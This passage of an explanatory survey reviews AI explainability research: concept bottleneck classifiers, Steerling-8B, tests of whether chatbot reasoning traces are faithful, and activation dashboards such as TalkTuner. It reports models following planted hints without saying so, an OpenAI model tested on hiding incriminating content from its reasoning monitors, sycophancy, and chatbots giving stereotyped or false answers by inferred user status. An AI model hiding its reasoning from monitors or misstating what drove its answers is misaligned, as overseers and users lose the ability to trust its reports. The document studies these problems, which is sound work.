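The table compares accuracy when all the concept models use an average of five concepts:

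| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | Everyday images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no concepts | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| De Santis and colleagues | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, concepts labeled on all images | 69.1% | 64.6% | Too expensive to run |
| LF-CBM, concepts from a language model | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM, concepts from a general image model | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

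The new method beats the earlier ones on all three datasets, but it is 3 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the original network. The gap is widest for skin lesions, where mistakes matter most. De Santis told MIT News that uninterpretable models still outperform his.

Allowing more concepts raises accuracy, but part of the gain comes from leakage. In bird classification, real concepts did better than nonsense words when each prediction used three to five. With ten or more, the two were about equally accurate. Even with five, models using nonsense words were far better than chance, so limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

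De Santis and colleagues also show how a person might use the explanations. Their model mistook one lesion for basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, because it had wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting this concept to zero gave the correct diagnosis. A dermatologist could make this correction, but a person checking her own skin with a phone could probably only read the concept's name.

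Automatic labeling makes the method cheap. Naming and marking cost about $0.16 per concept, or about $44 for the 278 bird concepts. GPT-4.1 marks 25 images at once to keep the cost down. In a test on the birds, it agreed with 69% of human labels this way and with 74% when marking one image at a time, although the human labels were themselves unreliable. Marking images one at a time for the everyday dataset would have raised the cost from $370 to $9,250. Label quality strongly affects accuracy, which fell from 72.2% to 56.8% on everyday images when an open-source model replaced GPT-4.1.

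Some of the concept names look doubtful. For example, the model associated harmless moles with skin tone, possibly because the highlighting on the example images misled GPT-4.1. De Santis and colleagues also acknowledge that only the final layer is readable. The part that detects each concept is still an ordinary neural network, and nobody has a systematic way to check whether it detects the concept or something that often accompanies it.

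### Adding missing concepts to a finished model

A sparse autoencoder may not find the concepts that people want. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trained one with 65,536 entries on the part of a vision-language model that processes images, using the ImageNet photographs. Their paper, *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), reports that the autoencoder had no entry for 27% to 45% of the concepts in two lists related to ImageNet.

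They also measured whether each entry matched a concept name and whether it could control the model's output. To test control, they turned up one entry at a time and asked the model to say in one word what it saw. Turning up the entry for "bread" made it answer "bread", but turning up the entry for "chocolate syrup" made it answer "cookie". Only 19% of entries scored above average on both measures. An entry can therefore have a sensible name and still have little effect on what the model says.

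Kulkarni and colleagues kept the 30,000 entries with the highest scores and added a small concept bottleneck for the requested concepts those entries lacked. Across three models, this improved the match with concept names by an average of 32.1% and control over the output by 14.5%, though both measures were low to begin with. In one model, control rose from 0.198 to 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the new entry for "canine" produced the answer "computer".

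In an article from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Kowshik Thopalli, one of the researchers, says that existing interpretability tools do not support what users require. He is mainly referring to scientists who build AI models into their work. A hospital could also request "pacemaker" as a concept and check whether its X-ray model responds to it. Software computed all the scores in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether the added concepts would help a radiologist. The finished model also doesn't have to rely on the requested concepts, because information still passes through the 30,000 older entries.

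### What dermatologists did with named criteria

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues tested a melanoma classifier that explains its diagnoses with the criteria dermatologists use. They share Ghassemi and colleagues' objection to heatmaps, and add that the highlighted area may contain a ruler or a surgical ink mark. But they don't think testing the model is enough, because a doctor also needs to know which feature led to the diagnosis.

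Chanda and colleagues' study involved 116 clinicians, according to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, a later paper on a different system. Clinicians were significantly more confident in their own diagnoses and trusted the system significantly more when it gave the named criteria than when it gave no explanations. Chanda and colleagues also measured accuracy, but they do not claim in their abstract that it improved over unexplained AI.

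Greater confidence helps only if the diagnosis is right, because a dermatologist who is confident but wrong sees less reason to ask a colleague or take a biopsy. The study also found that the system's explanations agreed closely with those of dermatologists. This makes them plausible but does not show that they are faithful.

A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find an improvement. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while a device tracked their eye movements. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) by 2.8 percentage points over AI without explanations, or about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. They looked at more points on the image when they disagreed with the system, a sign that these cases took more mental effort. It is unclear from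 this average improvement whether they rejected more of the system's mistakes or only followed its correct advice more often, as the physicians who saw boxes on X-rays seem to have done.

Chanda and colleagues write that the GDPR requires all algorithm-based decisions to be interpretable by end users. This overstates the law, because the right CK used belongs to the person affected by an automated decision, not to a doctor using diagnostic software.

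### Language models with named concepts

Language models generate text about far more subjects than any list of concepts could cover. Researchers working on image generators had already met this problem and addressed it by splitting the bottleneck into two channels. One contains named concepts, and the other carries whatever those concepts leave out. A training penalty discourages the two from overlapping.

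The company Guide Labs uses both channels in Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in blanked-out words and can produce several words at a time. To get enough concept labels, Guide Labs extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. It then trained an annotator, which labeled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, code, mathematics and academic prose.

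The concept module sits just before the layer that chooses the words. The score of each candidate word is a sum:

score of a word = named concepts + unnamed channel + remainder

Suppose a word scores 5.0, of which 3.0 comes from named concepts, 1.5 from the unnamed channel and 0.5 from the remainder. These parts add up exactly to the score, so nobody has to estimate how much each named concept contributed. But 40% of the score comes from outside the named concepts, so a user who sees only those concepts gets an incomplete explanation.

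Steerling-8B can also trace an output to words in the prompt and to similar passages in its training data. Measuring the effect of a word usually means deleting it, which can leave an input unlike anything in a model's training data. Steerling-8B was trained on text with blanks, so it can treat a deleted word as a blank. A person can also turn a concept up or down and regenerate the answer without retraining the model.

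Madsen and colleagues make two claims about the cost in capability:

- Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.
- In smaller models trained with and without the concept module, the module caused a small, fixed loss that did not grow as the amount of computing power increased a thousandfold.

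The comparison with other companies' models can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training. The smaller models provide better evidence because they differ mainly in the module. Madsen and colleagues also report that larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. If this trend continues, interpretability would require a smaller relative sacrifice as models grow, but Steerling-8B is small compared with the models behind the leading chat assistants.

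All of these results come from the developer, and there is little independent evidence. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design and reproduces its main operations in a diagram and about 30 lines of code. This helps others check how the parts connect but does not test whether the concepts mean what their names suggest.

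*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested one of Guide Labs' main claims, that concepts can be used to correct a model's mistakes. It replaced Steerling-8B's concept scores with chosen values and compared the answers before and after. It also tested other techniques on Qwen 2.5, an ordinary language model. It concluded that such methods "cannot correct language model errors", even when the model's internal representations contain nearly all the relevant information.

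This seriously challenges the claim, although it may not apply to every use. The paper describes the 33,732 concepts as medical, whereas Guide Labs built a general library. General concepts may be enough to change a text's subject or tone but too coarse to correct a specific error. Leakage is also possible, because each named concept in Steerling-8B, like the veil in the skin app, has a score between 0 and 1, and that score could carry information beyond what the concept's name describes.

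### Verdict by the five tests

| Test | Image classifiers | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Is it faithful? | The final layer is exact, but leakage can make the names misleading. | The sum is exact, but part of it has no name, and nobody outside the company has shown that the names are accurate. |
| Can a layperson understand it? | The words are usually readable. Judging whether "blue-white veil" is right takes training. | Single concepts may be. A long answer could involve far too many to read. |
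| Does it improve the user's judgement? | Slightly, for dermatologists in one study. No study here shows that users reject more wrong answers. | Not shown. |
| Can the user act on it? | Yes. She can correct a concept and see the answer change. | She can turn concepts up or down, but an independent test failed to correct errors this way. |
| Can it run in a product? | Yes, at little extra cost, but with some loss of accuracy. Its error rate for answers is known, but not how often leakage decides them. | Yes, for a small model. The concept module takes up 4% of its parameters. |

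Image classifiers with named concepts are closer to deployment than heatmaps, at least for experts in fields that already have agreed criteria, such as those for knee arthritis. Before release, a developer should still test them with nonsense names and with edited photographs that keep the named feature but change everything around it. Concept-based language models are at an earlier stage. The largest public one in August 2026 was Steerling-8B, so users of the leading chat assistants have to rely on other kinds of explanation.

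## The reasoning that chat assistants display

Chat assistants explain their answers in ordinary language, often without being asked. A user who wants to know whether her landlord can keep her deposit gets an answer, some reasons for it, and perhaps an account of how the model "thought" about her question. These explanations are easier to read than a heatmap or a list of concepts, and she can ask for clarification if she doesn't follow them. But the model writes them by predicting one word after another, as it does all its text, and this process doesn't ensure that the reasons match the computation that produced the answer.

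### What the user sees

Assistants show their reasoning in three forms:

- A **reasoning trace** is the text a model writes before its answer. DeepSeek R1, an open model released in 2025, makes the whole trace available.
- A **summary** is a shorter version of the trace.
- An **explanation after the answer** gives reasons for something the model has already said.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the reasoning traces instead of the traces themselves.

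Few people would read full reasoning traces. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) report in *ReTrace* that one small model from the DeepSeek R1 family writes more than 15,000 tokens on an average mathematics question. Their software uses another language model to divide a trace into labelled steps, which the reader can open one at a time. In a study, 18 participants understood the reasoning more accurately and with less effort in this form than as raw text. Felder and colleagues do not claim that the trace describes what the model computed.

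When each form is written affects how faithful it can be. A trace can influence the answer because the model takes it as input when writing the answer, whereas an explanation written afterwards cannot. But the answer may not depend on the trace's apparent meaning. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models reached correct answers after traces that made no sense to a reader. The model also does a lot of computation to produce each word, and the text doesn't show it. For example, Anthropic's researchers found that a model described the schoolbook method for an addition it had done differently. A summary can omit still more, such as a sentence in which the model settled for a guess.

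### Planting a hint

Suppose the tenant asks, "Can my landlord keep my deposit to pay for repainting?" and the assistant says yes. She opens a new chat and asks again, adding "I'm fairly sure he can't," and it says no. If she gets the same results each time she repeats the test, her opinion changed the answer, and an explanation that cites tenancy law but not her opinion is unfaithful, even if it gets the law right.

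Researchers run this test on large sets of questions with known answers. They add a hint, find the answers it changed, and calculate how often the model admits using it:

admission rate = changed answers whose explanation mentions the hint ÷ all changed answers

If a hint changes 40 answers and 10 of the explanations mention it, the admission rate is 25%.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made the test well known. One hint was a set of worked examples, placed before the real question, in which the correct option was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then picked (A) more often. Across 13 tasks, hints like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, while the models' explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

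Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models that write long traces. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These traces included what had decided the answer more often than the explanations from 2023 did, but most still left it out.

Those models are now old, and the test works less well on newer ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that planted hints rarely mislead capable models, which leaves few changed answers to examine. It quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company says it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Users benefit when hints no longer mislead models so easily, but a model that ignores planted hints may still respond to an influence that researchers didn't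 think to test, such as the tone of the question, and leave it out of its explanation.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. They show that a trace can look innocent when the model has a reason to hide something, but not that Astra misleads ordinary users, such as a tenant asking about her deposit. A user who sees only a summary of the trace is less able to notice such concealment than OpenAI's monitors, which examine the trace itself.

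Astra also uses a "looped" design, which runs its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a word, so more of the computation can happen outside the text. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all.

### Explanations that rest on different words

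Researchers can also look for unfaithful explanations without planting anything. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used feature attribution to rank the words of a question by their influence, once on the model's answer and once on the explanation it wrote afterwards, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that they were identical, and 0 means that they were unrelated.

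In one example, the model chose "windy" in a question about sailing, and the word "sails" contributed strongly to that choice. Its most consistent explanation relied on the same words as the choice did and said that wind fills the sails, while its least consistent one relied on "calm seas". Both explanations were fluent, and a user would normally see only one.

For a small Llama model on everyday reasoning questions, the average correlation was 0.18 with one attribution method and 0.42 with another. With the first method, the best of five explanations averaged 0.32 and the worst 0.05. Explanations for right answers were no more consistent than those for wrong ones, so a user could not rely on a high correlation to decide whether to accept an answer.

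Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer the more consistent explanations. This also helped on new subjects, but an improvement under one attribution method did not carry over to the other. Training for faithfulness in this way may therefore only raise the score on one imperfect measure.

A user can check a counterfactual explanation herself by asking the assistant for the smallest change to her question that would reverse its answer, then asking the changed question in a new chat. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) automated this check in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten open models on judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence followed from another. A model passed if its answer to the edited text changed. The pass rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

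Asking for a better explanation can make it more plausible but less faithful. When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits were smaller and fell more often on words that people had marked as important, but they reversed the answer less often.

### Predicting the model's next answer

The best case for these explanations comes from tests of whether they help an observer predict the model's answers. Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should make the model's answers to similar questions easier to predict. If the explanation for a heart disease diagnosis is mainly the patient's age, an observer should be able to guess the model's diagnosis for a younger patient.

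Their test starts with a real record, such as a patient's, about which a model gives an answer and an explanation. The researchers then find another real record that differs in at most two details. Five other language models predict what the first model will answer about it, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

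score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the score is 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. All the models scored above zero, from 11% to 36.5%, and the conclusion was the same when the predictors saw reasoning traces instead of explanations. This is substantial evidence that the explanations contain some information about how the models behave.

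But for the models whose figures the paper lists, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. One of these explanations came from GPT-5.2, which had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

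The scores also overstate how much models know about themselves. An explanation may help a predictor simply because it discusses the case sensibly, whichever model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the score fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, so another model's explanation was nearly nine-tenths as useful. The drop was between 1.7 and 4.3 points for all five model families, and this small but consistent difference is the part of the score that suggests real self-knowledge.

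*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar overlap with three small open models that answered questions about a text. A step-by-step trace improved another model's accuracy in predicting their answers by 18 to 24 percentage points, while an explanation written after the answer improved it by only 3 to 4. Traces from Llama 3 raised accuracy by 24.0 points on Llama 3's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on the other two models' answers, so about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama 3.

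People seem to gain much less from a model's explanations than other models do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a study in which 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without its explanations and 63.4% with them, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some participants found a rule in the explanation and applied it correctly to the new question, but others relied on a convincing detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. The study was small and the model is old, but the result suggests that an explanation that helps a model may not help a person.

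### Eight problems and four kinds of explanation

Users usually care more about whether an assistant's current answer is right than about predicting its behavior. Palod and colleagues tested whether people could judge the correctness of answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited people who had finished high school, because such participants would understand the vocabulary but could rarely solve the problems. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

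The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw R1's full trace, a summary of it by GPT-4o-mini, arguments for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments. The table shows how many right and wrong answers out of 100 each group accepted:

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
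|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Full trace | 75 | 54 | 21 |
| Summary of the trace | 66 | 51 | 15 |
| Arguments for | 74 | 58 | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 21 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a trace accepted 15 more right answers per hundred and no more wrong ones. They judged 60.4% of all answers correctly, the same as people who saw arguments on both sides. These figures don't support what Palod and colleagues write about traces in their abstract, where they call traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" and say that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. That description fits the arguments for the answer better, since these did raise acceptance of wrong answers, though they raised acceptance of right answers by more.

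The paper also concludes that explanations increase "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in its own measurements, false trust was highest in the group without explanations, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four groups.

Users accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against the answer. Summaries also helped, but less. The two-sided format may therefore be best for someone who would lose a lot by acting on a wrong answer. It also avoids the problem of faithfulness, because the arguments are about the answer and aren't presented as a description of how R1 reached it.

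But the sample is too small to settle much. Each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so chance could easily produce a difference of 13 or 14 points between two groups. The true margin is probably wider, because each person made eight of these judgements. The 15-point effect of traces on right answers is borderline, and the 7-point effect of two-sided arguments on wrong answers could be due to chance.

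It is also unclear how the results would carry over to a more accurate assistant. If the assistant is right 90 times in 100 and the user accepts its answers at the rates for full traces, then out of 100 answers she avoids about 5 wrong ones but rejects 22 or 23 right ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is about five times as harmful to her as rejecting a right one. In practice, she would probably become less suspicious as she got used to the assistant.

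Participants' opinions were a poor guide to where the explanations came from. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes in 83.0% of responses about the arguments in favor, which a different model had written without seeing R1's reasoning, and in 56.5% of responses about R1's actual traces.

A trace that seemed unhelpful could still be useful. When participants found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% correctly. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7% and judged 55.8% correctly. A muddled trace may have led participants to reject wrong answers. If so, a company that replaces the trace with a tidy summary could remove a warning sign.

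### When the user knows something the assistant doesn't

The tenant may know something about her case that she hasn't told the assistant, such as that her landlord agreed in a text message to pay for the repainting. If the assistant then says he can keep the deposit, she should reject that conclusion, even if its argument is convincing.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether displayed reasoning makes this harder. 752 people played hiring managers and decided whether to hire each of 40 candidates. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave recommendations based on each candidate's education and experience. For the last 20 candidates, the participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than education or experience and which they knew the AI didn't have. They made their own decision first, then saw the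 recommendation and decided again.

One group saw only the words "AI is thinking" before each recommendation, another saw brief reasoning, and the third saw extensive reasoning. The researchers had edited the reasoning to resemble what ChatGPT and Gemini show. For the last 20 candidates, people agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The reasoning could not have contained information about personality fit, which people knew more about than the AI did, so it gave them no good reason to defer to the AI on that.

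The extra rating improved decisions in all three groups, but less in those that saw reasoning. Accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning. Part of this difference arose because reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, when they and the AI had the same information, which left them less room to improve.

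Shortening the text did not solve the problem, so a summary may carry the same risk as a full trace, at least when every line supports the recommendation, as every line did here. Chen and colleagues suggest that an assistant could ask users what they know before advising them. The tenant might benefit more from a question about written agreements than from another paragraph of reasoning.

### Errors that readers notice and errors they miss

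Displayed reasoning can only warn people of a mistake if they notice what is wrong with it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a moral judgement about an image, with step-by-step reasoning. They had put errors into most of the reasoning, and they asked whether it contained a factual or logical error. These are the shares of people who answered yes:

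| Reasoning shown | Reported an error |
|---|---|
| No error added | 15.5% |
| Missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Omissions were the hardest errors to spot, and also the most common in reasoning that vision-language models produced on their own. Confident words such as "definitely" and "obvious" made people less likely to report errors but did not change how much they said they trusted the system. People who agreed with the model's verdict also tended to report fewer errors. The question told participants to look for a problem, so ordinary users probably notice fewer errors.

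Readers are worst at noticing omissions, so they are likely to miss unfaithful reasoning in which a model follows a hint without mentioning it. In the study by Park and colleagues, a careful reader could at least compare the reasoning with the image. The tenant can't check whether an explanation has left out the influence of her own opinion unless she asks the question again without stating it.

Contradictions in an explanation can warn readers that the answer may be wrong. In the chatbot experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Source links also reduced reliance on wrong answers. Editing explanations for consistency could therefore make them more pleasant to read but make the assistant's mistakes harder to catch. Like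 contradictions, arguments against an answer may give readers a reason for doubt that they would not have thought of themselves.

### Verdict by the five tests

| Test | Traces and their summaries | Explanations after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it faithful? | Partly. A trace can influence the answer, but it may leave out what decided it, and a summary may leave out more. | Partly. They help to predict the model, but only slightly better than another model's explanation would. |
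| Can a layperson understand it? | Summaries are readable. Full traces are too long for most people. | Yes, though feeling sure about the model's behavior does not mean predicting it correctly. |
| Does it improve the user's judgement? | Unclear. Traces helped in one small study, but displayed reasoning made people in a larger one defer too much. | Arguments for the answer make people accept more of everything. Arguments for and against look better, on the evidence of 25 people. |
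| Can the user act on it? | Yes. She can correct a false step or supply a missing fact and ask again. | Yes. She can ask what would reverse the answer and try it. |
| Can it run in a product? | It already does, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often current traces mislead. | It already does. In one set of tests, roughly 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading. |

None of these formats is ready for deployment in the sense used here, even though millions of people see them every day. Arguments for and against an answer should be the first format to get a larger trial. They add only a few hundred words and require no access to the model's internals, and a company with an existing assistant could test them on questions with known answers within weeks.

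## Dashboards that show a chatbot's internal state

A chatbot's answer can depend on who seems to be asking, and its written explanation may not mention this. For example, the tenant asking about her deposit might get a shorter answer if her spelling suggests that she left school early. Some researchers have therefore built dashboards that display readings from the model's activations beside the chat. Some show what the model has inferred about the user, and others show how the chatbot is likely to behave.

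### TalkTuner's panel and how it gets its readings

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel that shows the chatbot's guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. TalkTuner runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model that is now several generations old. Each guess starts as "unknown" and later appears with a confidence percentage. If a guess is wrong, the user can pin the right value and the chatbot rewrites its answer.

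Simply asking the chatbot what it has inferred doesn't work well. When Chen and colleagues asked it for the user's gender, it declined to guess in 88% of conversations. They trained linear probes instead:

1. Two language models wrote 13,900 conversations between a chatbot and invented users, such as a man or an older adult.
2. After the user's last message, the researchers added the beginning of a reply, "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the 5,120 activations at its last word in each layer.
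3. They fitted a probe for each category, such as older adults against all other ages, on 80% of the conversations, and tested it on the rest.

In the best layers, the probes' accuracy on the test conversations ranged from 94% for gender to 98% for age. The researchers dropped a non-binary category because gender identity was confused with sexual orientation in the generated conversations and the resulting probes.

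To override a guess, TalkTuner adds a fixed pattern to the activations while the chatbot writes its answer:

new activations = activations + N × w

Here *w* is a probe's list of weights and *N* sets the strength of the change. Suppose a layer has only two activations, 1 and 3, and the probe for high status has weights of 0.6 and −0.8. The probe's total is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.8, which gives a probability of 0.14. Adding three times the weights changes the activations to 2.8 and 0.6, which raises the total to 1.2 and the probability to 0.77. The later layers then compute the answer from activations that resemble those for a wealthier user.

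TalkTuner makes this change in ten layers with a strength of 8. It uses a second set of probes, which Chen and colleagues trained on the activations at the end of the user's own message. These probes were slightly worse at reading the attributes but better at changing the answers. In a test with 30 questions for each attribute, the chatbot answered every question under two opposite settings, and GPT-4 had to match the answers to the settings. It succeeded for 93% to 100% of questions with the second set and 80% to 93% with the first, compared with 50% for guessing.

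Some of the changes were alarming. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights, but when the user's socioeconomic status was set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

### What 19 users did with the panel

Chen and colleagues had 19 people, most of them students or researchers, plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine with three versions of the chatbot: without the panel, with the panel, and with the panel and its controls.

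After six turns of conversation, the guesses about age, gender and education matched participants' own descriptions 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), although the sample was too small to establish a difference. After one woman wrote that she didn't own any dresses, the panel showed her as a man with some schooling.

The panel can correctly show the model's guess about a user even when that guess is wrong. When the chatbot was recommending dresses to one man, he found that the panel showed his gender as female, which explained the recommendation.

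Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his status to low. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Users could find these differences without knowledge of neural networks, because they only had to compare two answers to the same question.

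Participants wanted to see the panel in future (6.11 out of 7) and to use its controls (6.00). Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its guesses about them were right. This is a poor basis for appropriate reliance, since a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still give her a bad exercise plan. Participants often trusted the chatbot less after discovering stereotyped answers, which may have been more useful. The study did not measure whether participants became better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

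### Whether the guesses hold up in real conversations

High probe accuracy doesn't prove that a model has formed a picture of its user. If someone writes that she has just retired, a program that only counts words could estimate her age. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple inputs such as the wording already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best possible prediction from the full input:

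share recovered = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the wording alone gives a score of 0.94 and the maximum is 1, a probe that scores 0.97 has recovered half of the range between them. Garg revisited four influential probing studies, including one on users' demographics. Some of their claims held up, but the input text alone largely explained others. A probe's accuracy is therefore not enough to establish that the model infers anything about the user. The override is stronger evidence because changing the activations changed the answers.

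The other concern is that language models wrote the training conversations, and real users rarely give such clear clues. TalkTuner's gender probe still reached a balanced accuracy of 85% on comments by 3,044 Reddit users. Later studies with other models are less encouraging. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), probes trained on real conversations predicted users' demographics better than simple baselines only in some of the later layers.

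Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on prompts that contained an explicit clue about the user. They based their method on *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), which had used TalkTuner's unfinished sentence to track a model's picture of the user over several rounds of conversation. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on prompts with clues but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, on a measure that counts every category equally. The correct answer in this test was the one the model itself chose in multiple-choice questions about the user, so the low scores show that the probes failed to read the model, however hard the users were to guess.

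Training on natural conversations raised the scores to about 0.7. Holmov and colleagues also developed a better way to override the guesses. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed the model's answer about the user to the chosen value 78% of the time, compared with 21% for a simpler method. But it also changed answers about the user's other attributes 37% of the time on average. A user who corrects her age might therefore unknowingly change the model's guess about her education.

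### From a trait to a direction and a score

Three researchers at the MIT Media Lab built a dashboard for the chatbot's own behavior, which they describe in *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025). It shows traits such as empathy and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. For each trait, the researchers found a direction in the model's activations:

1. A language model wrote five pairs of opposite instructions. For empathy, one instruction asked for compassion, and its opposite told the chatbot to focus only on facts and dismiss the person's feelings.
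2. The chatbot answered 40 questions under each of the ten instructions.
3. Another language model rated the 400 responses, and the researchers discarded those that did not show the intended trait.
4. They averaged the activations over the remaining responses on each side and subtracted:

v = average for empathetic responses − average for unempathetic responses

With only two activations, the averages might be (3, 1) and (1, 1), so *v* is (2, 0). The score for any later activations *a* measures how far they extend along this direction:

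s = a·v / ‖v‖²

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching entries of *a* and *v*, and the bottom is the sum of the squared entries of *v*. If *a* is (1, 3) and *v* is (2, 0), the top is 1 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 2 and the bottom is 2² + 0² = 4, so the score is 0.5. The second activation has no effect on the score because the second entry of *v* is 0.

The software calculates each trait's score before the chatbot starts to write, so the score is a forecast of the reply. It then rescales the scores to let users compare traits. For empathy, a positive score appears as "empathetic" and a negative one as "unempathetic".

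### A popular chart that changed little

In the 2025 study, 80 people wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot that ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. They predicted how strongly it would show each trait and then chatted with it for up to ten minutes. About half first saw a circular chart of the scores, and the others saw only definitions of the traits.

The chart covered eight traits and their opposites, 16 labels in all. The "toxic" label never registered, and participants misjudged 11 of the other 15. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated.

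"Misjudged" here means that the predictions differed from the internal scores, and some of those scores were weak measures of their traits. Karny and colleagues tested the scores with instructions that asked for each trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for five traits, but only 56% or 57% for sycophancy and encouragement and 34% for hallucination, the tendency to invent facts. They also acknowledge that converting participants' coarse ratings to the chart's scale may have exaggerated the participants' errors. Still, the predictions were roughly in the right order, as people who expected more empathy tended to get it, with a correlation of 0.68.

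Participants rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, and those who saw it trusted their chatbot more afterwards than those who did not (5.60 compared with 5.13). But trust had not risen significantly more in their group, so the evidence that the chart caused the difference is weak. The chart did not change how people designed their chatbots. They wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions with it and 1.58 without it, and the finished chatbots had similar personalities.

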